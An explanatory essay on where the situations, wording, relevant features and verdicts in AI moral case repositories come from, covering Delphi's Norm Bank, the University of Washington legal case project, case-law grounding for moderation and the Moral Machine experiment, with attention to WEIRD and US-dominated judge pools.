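# Cultural provenance of the moral cases that guide globally deployed AI

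## What a moral case is and how it guides an AI system

A moral case is a description of a situation that calls for a moral judgment, such as a nurse wondering whether to tell a patient's daughter the diagnosis, or a man finding a wallet and keeping the cash. Teachers of medicine, law and business have long used cases, and courts in common-law countries decide new disputes by comparing them with old ones. Similarly, some AI researchers now collect situations, attach judgments to them, and use the collection to shape or check how a system such as a chatbot behaves. The origin of these cases matters because the people who supply the situations and judgments live in particular places and speak particular languages, while the systems have users almost everywhere.

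In work on AI, a *case* may call for a judgment on what somebody did or on how the AI should respond to a request. That judgment is its *verdict*, for example "acceptable" or "this response is appropriate". A *case repository* is a collection of cases with verdicts. A stored case used to decide a new, similar one is a *precedent*. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) borrows an old legal definition of a precedent as an earlier instance "taken as an example or rule for subsequent cases". A situation without a verdict can start a discussion but not settle it, so *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a University of Washington proposal, counts an entry as complete only if it includes a judgment on which AI responses are suitable.

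### Cases and written principles

The better-known way to steer a model is to write down a list of principles, which developers call a constitution. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, one model judges which of two answers better fits the list, and developers use its preferences to train another model. Anthropic's early constitution borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The public can read and debate such a list, and changing a line takes far less work than having annotators judge thousands of answers again.

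A list of principles does not settle how to apply them. Caputo gives the example of prayer, where some people hold that piety requires a covered head and others that it requires a bare one. Nobody can derive either rule from a principle in favour of piety. He also quotes Anthropic researchers who tried out a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. They conceded that a model's interpretation of this principle would be "culture-bound", would probably differ between languages and eras, and presumably depended on its training text. A constitution therefore has a cultural origin too, even if its text does not show it.

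A case settles how a principle applies, but only for one set of facts. Caputo, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, notes that any two cases are alike in countless respects and different in countless others, so someone has to decide which respects matter when applying one case to another. A *key dimension* of a case is a feature that its judges treat as relevant to the verdict. Caputo recommends combining principles and cases by having members of the public choose principles and then judge concrete applications of them. He wants those applications to come from varied cultural backgrounds because he thinks variety teaches a model more about what a principle means.

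### Retrieval, training and testing

The most literal way to use a case is as a precedent that the system looks up when it makes a decision. Chen and Zhang (2025) built and tested a procedure for this in *Case Law Grounding*. Suppose a forum moderator must decide whether to keep a comment that advertises a chat group. A program retrieves the fifteen past comments most similar to it. To measure similarity, a language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get nearby lists, and the program ranks the stored cases by their distance from the new one. The moderator then reads the fifteen cases with their past verdicts and marks those that apply. A similar case may not apply because it differs in some critical respect, for example if it involved a child and the new one does not. The program adopts the most common verdict among the marked cases.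 If verdicts tie, it adopts the verdict of the closest case among those tied, and if the moderator marked nothing, it adopts the verdict of the closest of all fifteen. Chen and Zhang also tested a version in which a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, does the marking.

Chen and Zhang compared the procedure with judging by written rules. The first task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three communities on the discussion site Reddit: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe personal conflicts and ask who was in the wrong. The second was to rate how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5, on behalf of people who had seen toxic posts but never been the target of one, and on behalf of people who had been targets. They recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 workers from the survey platform Prolific. Accuracy meant agreement with the moderators' actual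 decisions in the first task and with the group's average rating in the second. The table gives the gain in accuracy from using cases instead of rules, in percentage points.

| Group | Human judges | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: seen, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

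The gains are large but are based on little material. Each participant judged ten items, and the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old, and newer models may apply written rules better.

Participants also made their own decision after reading the precedents, which they were free to ignore. In the four groups where the procedure helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions by rules. Reading similar cases did little by itself; accuracy improved when the program derived the decision from the marked precedents. On r/AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions by rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that the forum's lenient moderation is part of the reason, but they lack the data to check. When precedents are binding, a judge passes on the verdicts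 of whoever settled the earlier cases, and can avoid this only by rejecting a case as inapplicable.

The number of retrieved cases also affected accuracy. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for one of the toxicity groups and about five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Very small numbers of cases gave erratic results. Chen and Zhang guess that much depends on how densely the stored cases surround the new one. If so, people whose problems are unlike anything in a repository would get poorer guidance from it than people whose everyday lives it covers well. This is an extrapolation, since the study compared interest groups and experiences of abuse, not countries.

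Cases also act on a model as training data. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the original model towards answers with a high predicted score. Every comparison is in effect a case with a verdict. Caputo compares the role of training data in a model to that of precedent for a judge. But a moderator can inspect the fifteen precedents behind a decision, whereas it is hard to tell which of many thousands of comparisons produced a trained model's answer, and correcting a verdict means training the model again. Caputo adds that models tend to reproduce the majority view in their data, so a few cases from a small society may have almost no effect.

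Training on a repository built for moral guidance is less common than training on judged examples in general. According to Caputo, nobody had yet used the University of Washington method to train or align a language model. That remark is still in the May 2026 version of his essay, but it may be out of date, because he first wrote the essay in spring 2024 and has since begun to work with the Washington team.

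A developer can also use a case as a test item. The model receives the situation without the verdict, and the developer compares its answer with the stored verdict. *CULEMO*, for instance, is a benchmark (a standard test for models) that presents events from several countries and scores answers about the emotions involved. A test item doesn't change the model, but it influences which faults developers notice and which version they release. If all the stored verdicts come from one society, the developer will score a model as wrong for answering the way people in another society would.

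### Four parts of cultural provenance

The *cultural provenance* of a case is the set of societies and languages that its situation, wording, relevant features and verdict come from. These four parts can have different origins, as an invented example for each shows.

The situation in a moral case comes from somebody's life. For example, a tenant asks whether she may withhold rent until her landlord repairs the heating. Her question presupposes a lease, a private landlord and a cold winter. A man who lives with his parents and brothers and gives his wages to his eldest brother also faces moral problems about money and housing, but a repository full of cases about tenants contains nothing close to his problems.

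A case's wording depends on who writes it and in which language. For example, a woman might ask whether she must lend money to her uncle. English has one ordinary word for a mother's brother and a father's brother, but Hindi has separate words. Someone writing the case in Hindi will therefore normally reveal which uncle it is, while someone writing in English can omit this detail without noticing.

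A case also includes the features that somebody thought relevant. Suppose a bakery assistant takes home unsold bread at closing time. One judge will want to know whether the owner has forbidden it, another whether the assistant has children to feed. Whoever chooses the key dimensions also determines which variations of the case the repository will contain. Caputo criticises the Washington method because experts name the dimensions at the start, which limits the cases to what that group finds relevant. Chen and Zhang's procedure partly automates the choice, because a retrieval program uses a measure of similarity to select the fifteen cases that anyone sees.

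The verdict comes from the *judge pool*, the people whose judgments a repository combines. Suppose a grown son takes a job abroad although his parents beg him to stay. Two judge pools may read the same words, agree on every fact and weigh the same features, but still disagree on whether he acted acceptably.

Recruiting new judges therefore fixes only one of the four, the verdict. A thousand people in Lagos can judge the case of the tenant without heating, but her situation, the words that describe it and the features the author chose to mention remain foreign to them.

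### WEIRD societies

Discussions of judge pools often use the acronym WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The label comes from *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), a review of who takes part in behavioural research. The review cites a count of participants in studies from the leading journals in six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Of these participants, 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted only of undergraduates on psychology courses.

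A narrow sample would do little harm if the people in it were typical of humanity. Henrich and colleagues tested whether WEIRD participants are typical by comparing industrialised societies with small-scale ones, Western societies with other industrialised ones, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. WEIRD participants were often outliers in moral reasoning, fairness, and even apparently basic matters such as the perception of visual illusions.

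The review is easy to overstate. Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to share much of their psychology, but argue that researchers who study only one population cannot tell which parts are shared and which are local. They leave open whether the differences between populations have cultural, environmental or genetic causes. Participants may also answer differently because they understood the task differently. This is a particular risk with moral cases, because readers fill in the details of a short story from their own experience. The label "WEIRD" is coarse, since it groups Texas with Sweden and treats most of humanity as a single category.

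*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) applies the concept to language models. It attributes part of the problem to the supply of text, since people outside WEIRD countries are less likely to be literate, to use the internet or to produce material that AI companies can easily collect. The same skew can therefore enter twice, through the people who judge a repository's cases and through the model that reads them.

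### Country, language and culture

A record of provenance has to distinguish country, language and culture, which datasets often merge. A country is a political unit with borders. A language may be spoken in many countries or in only part of one. Culture is harder to define, but a workable definition is the practices and expectations that members of a group learn from one another. Researchers tend to use language or country as a stand-in for culture because both are easier to observe. According to *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on the cultural capabilities of language systems, 72.8% of the papers it covers use language as their main stand-in, 22.2% use a country or region, and 5% use something else.

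A user's language does not reliably identify their culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a medical question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. These people differ in their beliefs about health and in the resources available to them. The paper explains that the habit of inferring culture from language persists because every question has a language, while users seldom describe their customs or institutions.

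Countries are no more reliable as a proxy for culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises benchmarks that assume each country has one homogeneous culture. One of them, SeaExam, even puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Another, LLM-GLOBE, treats Arabic as the sign of a "Middle Eastern culture", which leaves out Arabic speakers who live elsewhere.

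Models, too, respond to language and country as separate signals. In *CULEMO* (2025), adding the country's name to a prompt already in the local language raised GPT-4's accuracy by 1% in Spanish and 21% in Hindi, so the language alone had conveyed much less in Hindi. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) held the stated country fixed and changed only the language. Anthropic's Claude gave more collectivist answers in the user's native language than in English, while Google's Gemini gave less collectivist ones. Translating a prompt is therefore not enough to specify a society, and even naming a country leaves open which community within it is meant. For a case from that health worker in Oaxaca, the record would list Mexico as the country and Spanish or perhaps Zapotec as the language, and it would describe the culture in a few sentences because no existing label is adequate.

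## Where the situations and verdicts in existing repositories come from

The University of Washington team designed a four-step process for building a case repository. The team collects seed cases, asks experts for the key dimensions, has a language model write variations, and asks members of the public for verdicts. In 2023 it tried the first three steps on requests for legal advice, with a grant from OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme. The cultural provenance of legal cases is unusually easy to trace because laws differ between countries. A reader can often tell which country a legal case comes from, which is seldom possible with a case about friendship or table manners.

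### Seed cases and experts

The team gathered 33 seed cases, the original cases from which variations are generated. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe a legal problem and strangers reply, and the team lightly edited some of these for clarity and anonymity. Others came from the experience of a practising attorney on the team. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes the selection more fully. The cases covered family law, criminal procedure, housing and employment, and the team looked for variety in what the user wanted, who else the problem affected and how serious the damage was. The paper does not list country or legal system among the features the team varied.

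The main example Feng and colleagues use is a case from the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users across the United States. The games are free, but the company sells extras inside them, shows adverts, and sells users' data, as its terms of service disclose. The owner asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The University of Washington project website gives two more examples. In one, somebody invited onto the board of a local bookshop worries about owning shares in Barnes & Noble, an American chain. In the other, a tenant let a man stay as a favour, and the man now refuses to leave and has hit the tenant. The text names no country, but the lawful way to remove him depends on local housing law, so the correct answer is specific to a country.

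In August 2023 the team discussed these cases over Zoom with 20 legal professionals found through mailing lists and personal contacts. Feng and colleagues describe them as coming from the US and the UK. Cheong and colleagues later reported that one was in the UK, one in Mexico and the rest in the US. The discrepancy is small, but it concerns information that a provenance record should contain.

Each expert saw 20 randomly chosen cases, picked two to four of them, and had 10 to 15 minutes to note which kinds of AI response would be suitable and which features of the case mattered. The group then discussed the choices for about half an hour. Cheong and colleagues extracted 25 key dimensions from the discussions. Several concern the user's circumstances, such as nationality, immigration status and access to resources. One expert pointed out that interpreting Mexican or Colombian law requires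 attention to those countries' histories. *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, a University of Washington blog post about the workshops, also lists "cultural sensitivity" among the factors that experts raised.

The experts did think about other countries in general. On the mobile game case, however, they treated location as a question of whether the game operates in American states with a privacy law. A poster by Feng and colleagues quotes an attorney who gives California as the example. A lawyer in Nairobi or Seoul would more naturally ask about a national statute. The other dimensions for this case were whether advertisers also collect data, whether children play, what kind of data the company gathers, and how it words its terms of service. These would matter in many countries, although countries set different age limits for who counts as a child in data protection law.

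Experts chose their verdicts from a set of response types that the team derived from the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT models. The types included refusing, answering in general terms, giving specific facts and asking a follow-up question. The team's sample of a specific answer to the game company cites the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the California Consumer Privacy Act, so anyone who rates that answer is rating advice on American law.

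### Variations and public ratings

To enlarge the collection, Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a seed case, one key dimension and the number of variations they wanted. For the game company case, they chose the advertisers' data collection as the dimension and asked for three variations. GPT-4 produced the following.

| Version | Who collects the data | Where the company operates |
|---|---|---|
| Seed case | The company | All across the United States |
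| Variation 1 | The company, but not its advertisers | Across the United States |
| Variation 2 | Both, without sharing | "Nationwide" |
| Variation 3 | Both, and the advertisers share theirs | Across the United States |

GPT-4 followed the method, which is to change one feature of a case and keep the rest, including the country. A repository can therefore grow from 33 cases to 33,000 and remain just as American. In the second variation, GPT-4 even removed the country's name but kept the American assumption. If a Brazilian company owner asked a similar question, a retrieval program that compares texts might well pick this variation as a close match, and its wording would not show that the attached verdict concerned another legal system.

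Varying the country could break the pattern. On the project website, the team describes a version of the method that also gives the model remarks from the workshops, so that it can infer which values a dimension may take. The published remark about location is the attorney's comment about California. The model would probably use that remark to produce variations set in different American states, unless somebody added other countries by hand.

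The last step was to collect verdicts from the public. Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) would read a case with five responses and rate each response from 1 to 5 on three questions: how appropriate it is "to you", how likely it is to harm "you", and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. They could also correct variations that made no sense. The team had not yet piloted the task when it made the poster, and it promises pilot results on the project website but gives none there. Feng and colleagues do not specify where the workers would live, which matters because a worker in Manila who rates advice about Californian law as inappropriate "to you" may only mean that it does not apply in the Philippines.

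The team says it wants the people affected by a system to judge its cases. This means a representative sample of the public for a public chatbot, or the members of a community for a private one. A representative sample of the American public would not meet this standard for a chatbot with users in most countries.

Feng and colleagues describe case law as mainly a practice of Western legal systems, and they want future workshops to include experts on non-Western ones. Their concern about the choice of experts is fair, but the use of case law does not separate Western from non-Western systems. Courts in India, Nigeria and Singapore follow precedent, a practice they inherited from British rule, while France and Germany rely mainly on written codes. Reasoning from cases is also old outside the common law, for instance in the rulings that Muslim jurists give on individual questions. The narrower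 problem is that nearly all the people who decided which features of the repository's cases matter had trained or worked in one country.

### The English collections behind Delphi

Other collections are far larger and concern everyday morality. The best known is the Commonsense Norm Bank, which researchers assembled from older datasets to train Delphi, a model that reads a short description of an act and returns a judgment such as "it's rude". The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports 1.7 million judgments in the Norm Bank. The table shows where they come from. It also lists Scruples, which the researchers used for comparisons between two acts but did not count in the 1.7 million.

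| Collection | Source of the situations | Source of the label | Items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Reddit, an advice column, short stories | A worker writes a judgment, and a worker classifies it | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | Stories that workers wrote from Social Chemistry prompts | The writer supplies one moral and one immoral act | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts | Workers mark offensive content | 28,000 |
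| ETHICS (short scenarios) | Simple everyday scenarios, chosen to be clear-cut | Acceptable or not | 21,000 |
| Scruples | r/AmItheAsshole | Workers pick the less ethical of two acts | None |

Because Moral Stories builds on Social Chemistry, about 97% of the Norm Bank descends from Social Chemistry. The Norm Bank's provenance is therefore largely that of Social Chemistry.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collects 104,000 situations, each a single sentence or headline. Of these, 32,000 come from the titles of posts on r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal admissions, and 30,000 come from r/AmItheAsshole. Another 30,000 are sentences from a corpus of short everyday stories, and the remaining 12,000 are headlines from "Dear Abby", an American newspaper advice column. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, then wrote 292,000 "rules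 of thumb", one to five for each situation. One such rule is that it is rude to run a blender at 5am.

After a long qualification process, 137 workers took part in the study by Forbes and colleagues. Of these, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues say they studied the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America, and that other cultures may judge some acts quite differently, such as kissing on the cheek as a greeting.

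The writing guidelines hid this limit by requiring workers to make each rule understandable without the situation behind it and general enough to cover other situations. One example answer, written for a situation about not tipping a cashier, is that it is usually fine not to tip cashiers in shops. This is sensible advice in a country where customers tip waiters and are unsure whether to tip cashiers, but on its own in a dataset it reads like a rule for shops everywhere.

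The Norm Bank's size can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues expanded 292,000 rules into 1.5 million items by pairing acts with different amounts of context, turning statements into questions, and using a program to reverse judgments. For example, the program used "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to generate "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" with the answer no. The extra items help a model handle varied phrasing but contain no new opinions.

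*NormBank* (2023), a separate dataset with a similar name, records context more carefully. Its workers had to state the circumstances in which a behaviour is expected, acceptable or unexpected in a given setting. But the project recruited only English-speaking workers in the United States, so Americans still decided which circumstances matter.

### How disagreement becomes one label

People disagree about moral cases, so a dataset with one label per case has to remove that disagreement at some stage. ETHICS did so in advance by choosing clear-cut scenarios. Moral Stories leaves little room for disagreement because the person who writes the immoral act also decides that it is immoral. A situation that seems clear-cut to the people who select it may still divide people elsewhere, and neither method would reveal this.

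Forbes and colleagues kept more information. The worker who classified a rule recorded the judgment its author had intended, on a scale from very bad to very good, even if the worker disagreed with it. The worker then estimated what share of people would agree, in five bands from under 1% to over 90%. Their example of a controversial statement, with about 50% agreement, is that it is okay to have an abortion. A single worker's guess is a weak substitute for asking people, and the question did not specify which people, but it does mark some verdicts as contested. When Jiang and colleagues converted Social Chemistry into training data, they used the judgment as the label, reduced to positive, neutral or negative. They do not describe using the estimate of agreement.

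The lost disagreement can't be recovered for most rules, because Forbes and colleagues collected only 365,000 classifications for 292,000 rules. The exception is a set of 400 rules that 50 workers each classified. In this set, women, city dwellers, more educated workers and workers from Democratic-leaning states tended to expect slightly more people to agree with a judgment. The largest coefficient was about 0.10, and age and social class made no significant difference. The workers were a fairly uniform group of Americans, so the result doesn't show how far people in Cairo or Jakarta would differ.

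The public version of the dataset also omits the demographic details. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reuses the 400 rules, but its researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the workers' gender, age and income. Most later users presumably downloaded the public file without those details.

A model trained on such data learns to estimate *p(j | s)*, the probability of a judgment *j* given a situation *s*. Training minimizes the total of −log *p(j | s)* over all training pairs. Suppose ten workers judge one act, and seven call it rude and three call it fine. The total is smallest when the model assigns 70% to "rude" and 30% to "fine". If the dataset keeps only the majority label, the model will learn to assign nearly all the probability to "rude". Even when a model learns the split, users won't see it if the model displays only the most likely answer.

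Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a model like Delphi can at best reproduce what a poll of the original population would have found when the data was collected.

### The dispute over Delphi

On test items that the researchers had held back from the Norm Bank, Delphi matched the crowd's labels 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, then among the strongest general models, matched them 79.5% of the time without being given examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip a model to predict human moral judgment. But the test items come from the same sources and the same kind of judges as the training items, so Delphi's score measures only how well it predicts such judges' labels on similar items. If the workers had shared a local prejudice, reproducing it would have raised the score.

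Jiang and colleagues themselves report some failures of this kind. Delphi labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, so it had learned something about customs in both countries. But it also labeled eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive.

In a larger test, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences overall, but with about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class and about 3% for groups defined by continent or region of origin, such as people from the Middle East or Africa. Some of this disagreement may come from the wording, because "have the right" can describe the world as it is, and in some places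 poor people cannot own property in practice. When the researchers changed the phrase to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%. The remaining disagreements, which the ambiguous wording cannot explain, included answers about homeless people and people from North Korea.

Early users of Delphi found cruder faults. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how Delphi rated spending $15,000, or even $15 million, on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. Users also got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

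Talat and colleagues object to the whole enterprise as well as to such errors. They argue that a model of morality would need a representative sample of all the situations that call for moral judgment, and they doubt that anyone could say what such a sample looks like. They see ethics as something people work out through debate and dissent, which an average of opinions at one moment cannot replace. They also deny that Delphi is merely descriptive, because a machine built to answer "it's wrong" gives people instructions on how to act.

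Critics of Delphi also complain that its data mix different kinds of judgment. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee both if you are Mormon and if you are pregnant. The first answer concerns one religious community's rule, and the second concerns health. This is a serious confusion in a repository used worldwide, because it presents a rule that binds members of a church in the same form as advice for everybody.

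Jiang and colleagues reply to much of this in the journal version. They now describe Delphi as predicting the judgments of US participants, who they acknowledge were mostly educated, white crowd workers. They say that releasing the judgments does not mean endorsing them, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. In their view, learning from many people's verdicts still leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing down principles would. They also propose using principles to correct the crowd's prejudices, following the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted moral theory to move back and forth between general principles and particular judgments.

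Narrowing the claim to US participants answers the charge that the researchers mistook American opinion for morality itself, but it does not help a user in Colombo who is told "it is normal" without being told whose norm it is. In the methods section, Jiang and colleagues still describe one of Delphi's tasks as predicting whether "general society" agrees with a statement. The argument about researchers' values is also weaker than it looks, because researchers who collect verdicts choose the website and the workers, even though they do not choose the answers. In this case, those choices largely determined which country the verdicts came from. Jiang and colleagues concede that some such choices were unavoidable.

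The attempt to correct Delphi filled gaps in the topics it covered but still treated crowd workers' answers as the standard. At least three crowd workers checked each of Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions that visitors had put to its public version, many of them about gender, race, religion or nationality. Training on the results cut the disagreement with human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%.

### Topics that the sources leave out

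Adding judges from more countries would not supply situations that nobody posted. According to Talat and colleagues, r/AmItheAsshole supplies all or a substantial part of three of the datasets behind Delphi: Scruples, Social Chemistry and Moral Stories. It provides 29% of the situations in Social Chemistry, and r/AmItheAsshole and r/confessions together provide about 60%. Forbes and colleagues print five randomly chosen examples from r/AmItheAsshole. One writer tells a friend and her family to move out, and the others choose friends over family, avoid a sick girlfriend, refuse household chores, and ban a former partner from a Spotify account. All five examples concern private life at home or among friends, and none involves an employer, an official or a teacher.

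Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, prepared 847 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and 1,048 from CMoralEval, a Chinese benchmark, for an experiment with language models. They noticed that authority appeared very differently in the two sets. The Reddit posts were mostly about conflicts within families, while the Chinese cases were mostly about institutions. They therefore split authority into two dimensions named after the Confucian concepts of *xiào*, the duty of children towards their parents, and *zhōng*, loyalty to an institution. The split improved their predictions of which acts get a harsh verdict.

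The contrast reflects how the two collections were compiled as well as where, so it doesn't show that Chinese people worry about institutions and Americans about their relatives. Reddit users post what troubles them, and r/AmItheAsshole invites personal quarrels, whereas CMoralEval was compiled as a test. Li and colleagues also discarded much of the original benchmark and rewrote its multiple-choice questions as first-person stories. Whatever the reason for the contrast, a repository built only from the Reddit posts would have many precedents for a quarrel about a wedding and few for an employee whose manager asks her to conceal a mistake.

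Reddit's audience is also geographically skewed. Li and colleagues cite the company's figures for the last quarter of 2024, when an average of 48.0 million people a day used the site in the United States and 53.7 million in the rest of the world. The United States, with about 4% of the world's population, therefore had 47% of daily users. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that the United States accounts for 48% of visits, the United Kingdom for 6.4% and Canada for 6.3%, so these three mainly English-speaking countries make up about 61%. These figures cover the whole site in one period, several years after Forbes and colleagues collected their posts. They also measure readership, and readers may differ from the people who post or vote. The share of users from English-speaking countries is probably even larger on English-language forums such as r/AmItheAsshole, but site-wide figures cannot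 confirm this.

### The make-up of the judge pool

The effect of an unrepresentative judge pool on a verdict is a matter of simple arithmetic. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any dataset. Two groups judge the same act. In group A, 70% find it acceptable, and in group B, 35% do. The repository's judges are 80% A and 20% B, while the system's users are 30% A and 70% B. The overall level of endorsement is each group's rate multiplied by its share, added together:

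- Judges: 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 35% = 63%
- Users: 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 35% = 45.5%

Most of the judges accept the act, so the repository stores "acceptable" even though most of the users reject it. With these rates, the verdict changes when group A's share of the judges falls below about 43%. Hiring more judges in the same proportions only makes the estimate of 63% more precise.

If the repository records each judge's group, its makers can correct the total afterwards. They count each judge from A as 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375 of a person and each judge from B as 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5 people, which brings the result to 45.5%. The correction makes the result less precise, because a small number of judges now determine much of it. With 1,000 judges, 200 of them from B, the weighted result is about as reliable as one from 390 judges recruited in the right proportions. If the pool contains nobody from B,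 weighting can't show what B thinks, and this is roughly the case for people outside the United States in Social Chemistry.

Correcting the total does not remove the disagreement either. In group A, 70% disagree with the new verdict, "unacceptable", just as 65% of group B disagreed with the old one. This disagreement stays visible only if the repository stores both rates instead of a one-word verdict.

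Some newer datasets do record who judged. For the PRISM Alignment Dataset (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers, and linked every rating to a survey of the person who gave it. Participants wrote their own opening messages, so they supplied the situations as well as the verdicts, although nearly all the conversations were in English. In D3CODE (2024), Aida Davani and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people in 21 countries how offensive they found about 4,500 online comments, and also recorded their moral values. The comments were in English too, so only the verdicts vary in origin. In the Community Alignment dataset (2025), people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made nearly 200,000 comparisons between AI answers. UniMoral (2025) contains judgments on moral dilemmas in six languages.

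Most of these datasets collect ratings of AI answers or of offensive language, and only UniMoral is devoted to moral dilemmas. Spreading participants across many countries also leaves few in each. If PRISM's participants were spread evenly, there would be 20 per country, and a percentage from 20 people has a margin of error of roughly 20 points in either direction. That is too wide to say with confidence whether a majority in that country finds an act acceptable, unless opinion there is very one-sided.

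## How moral judgments differed by country in the Moral Machine experiment

Twenty people per country are too few to compare countries. The largest attempt to compare them with bigger samples is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The researchers, who worked at universities in the United States, Canada and France, supplied the situation, the pictures and the features that vary, and visitors from around the world supplied only the verdicts. Because people everywhere judged the same kind of case, the experiment is useful for comparing how different groups judge.

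### The dilemmas

In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and there are two possible outcomes. In one example, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. Users answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they prefer, and they cannot abstain or toss a coin.

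Each side has one to five characters of 20 types, including a baby in a stroller, a female doctor, a homeless person and a dog. A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six features of the characters (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each feature. The remaining dilemma mixes characters at random. Three features of the situation also vary across dilemmas: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors allow about 26 million dilemmas, so a user is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

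The Moral Machine site opened in English in June 2016. Between November 2016 and March 2017, the team added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Two bilingual native speakers of each language translated the text, then translated it back as a check.

### How the researchers measured a preference

Because several features change at once, a single choice does not reveal why the user made it. Awad and colleagues therefore calculated an *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) for each factor. This is the difference that one feature makes to a group's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else that varies. They treated each side of a dilemma as one observation, with the value 1 if the user spared the group and 0 if not. For age, the AMCE is

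AMCE = P(spared | younger group) − P(spared | older group)

The program assigned the other features at random, so younger groups crossed legally or sat in the car about as often as older groups, and these features did not distort the comparison. The team weighted the observations to compensate when the program showed some versions more often than others.

The AMCE for age was 0.49, which means that users spared the younger group in about 74.5% of age dilemmas. The AMCE here is the probability of sparing the younger group minus the probability of sparing the older one. Users spare exactly one group in each dilemma, so the two probabilities sum to one. If *p* is the probability for the younger group, then *p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, which gives *p* = 0.745.

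The table applies the same conversion to all nine factors. The worldwide values come from *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024), a review of the debate about the experiment. The ranges across countries are rough values taken from the axes of charts that Awad and colleagues published.

| Preference | Worldwide AMCE | Share of choices for this side | Rough range of AMCE across countries |
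|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Legal crossing over illegal | 0.35 | 67.5% | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% | 0 to 0.3 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% | 0 to 0.2 |
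| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% | 0 to 0.09 |

An AMCE above zero means users in a country chose that side more than half the time. For the top six preferences, all the countries in the charts lean the same way and differ only in how strongly. Users in a country with an AMCE of 0.4 for age spare the younger group in 70% of dilemmas, and users in a country with 0.6 do so in 80%. A repository that stored only the majority's answer to "young or old?" would hold the same verdict for both.

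The difference in strength matters when two preferences conflict, as they do in most moral cases. Suppose two children run across on red while two elderly people in the other lane cross on green. Users in a country where people care a lot about age and little about traffic signals may favour the children, while users in a country with the opposite priorities may favour the elderly pair, even though both groups would agree about each factor on its own.

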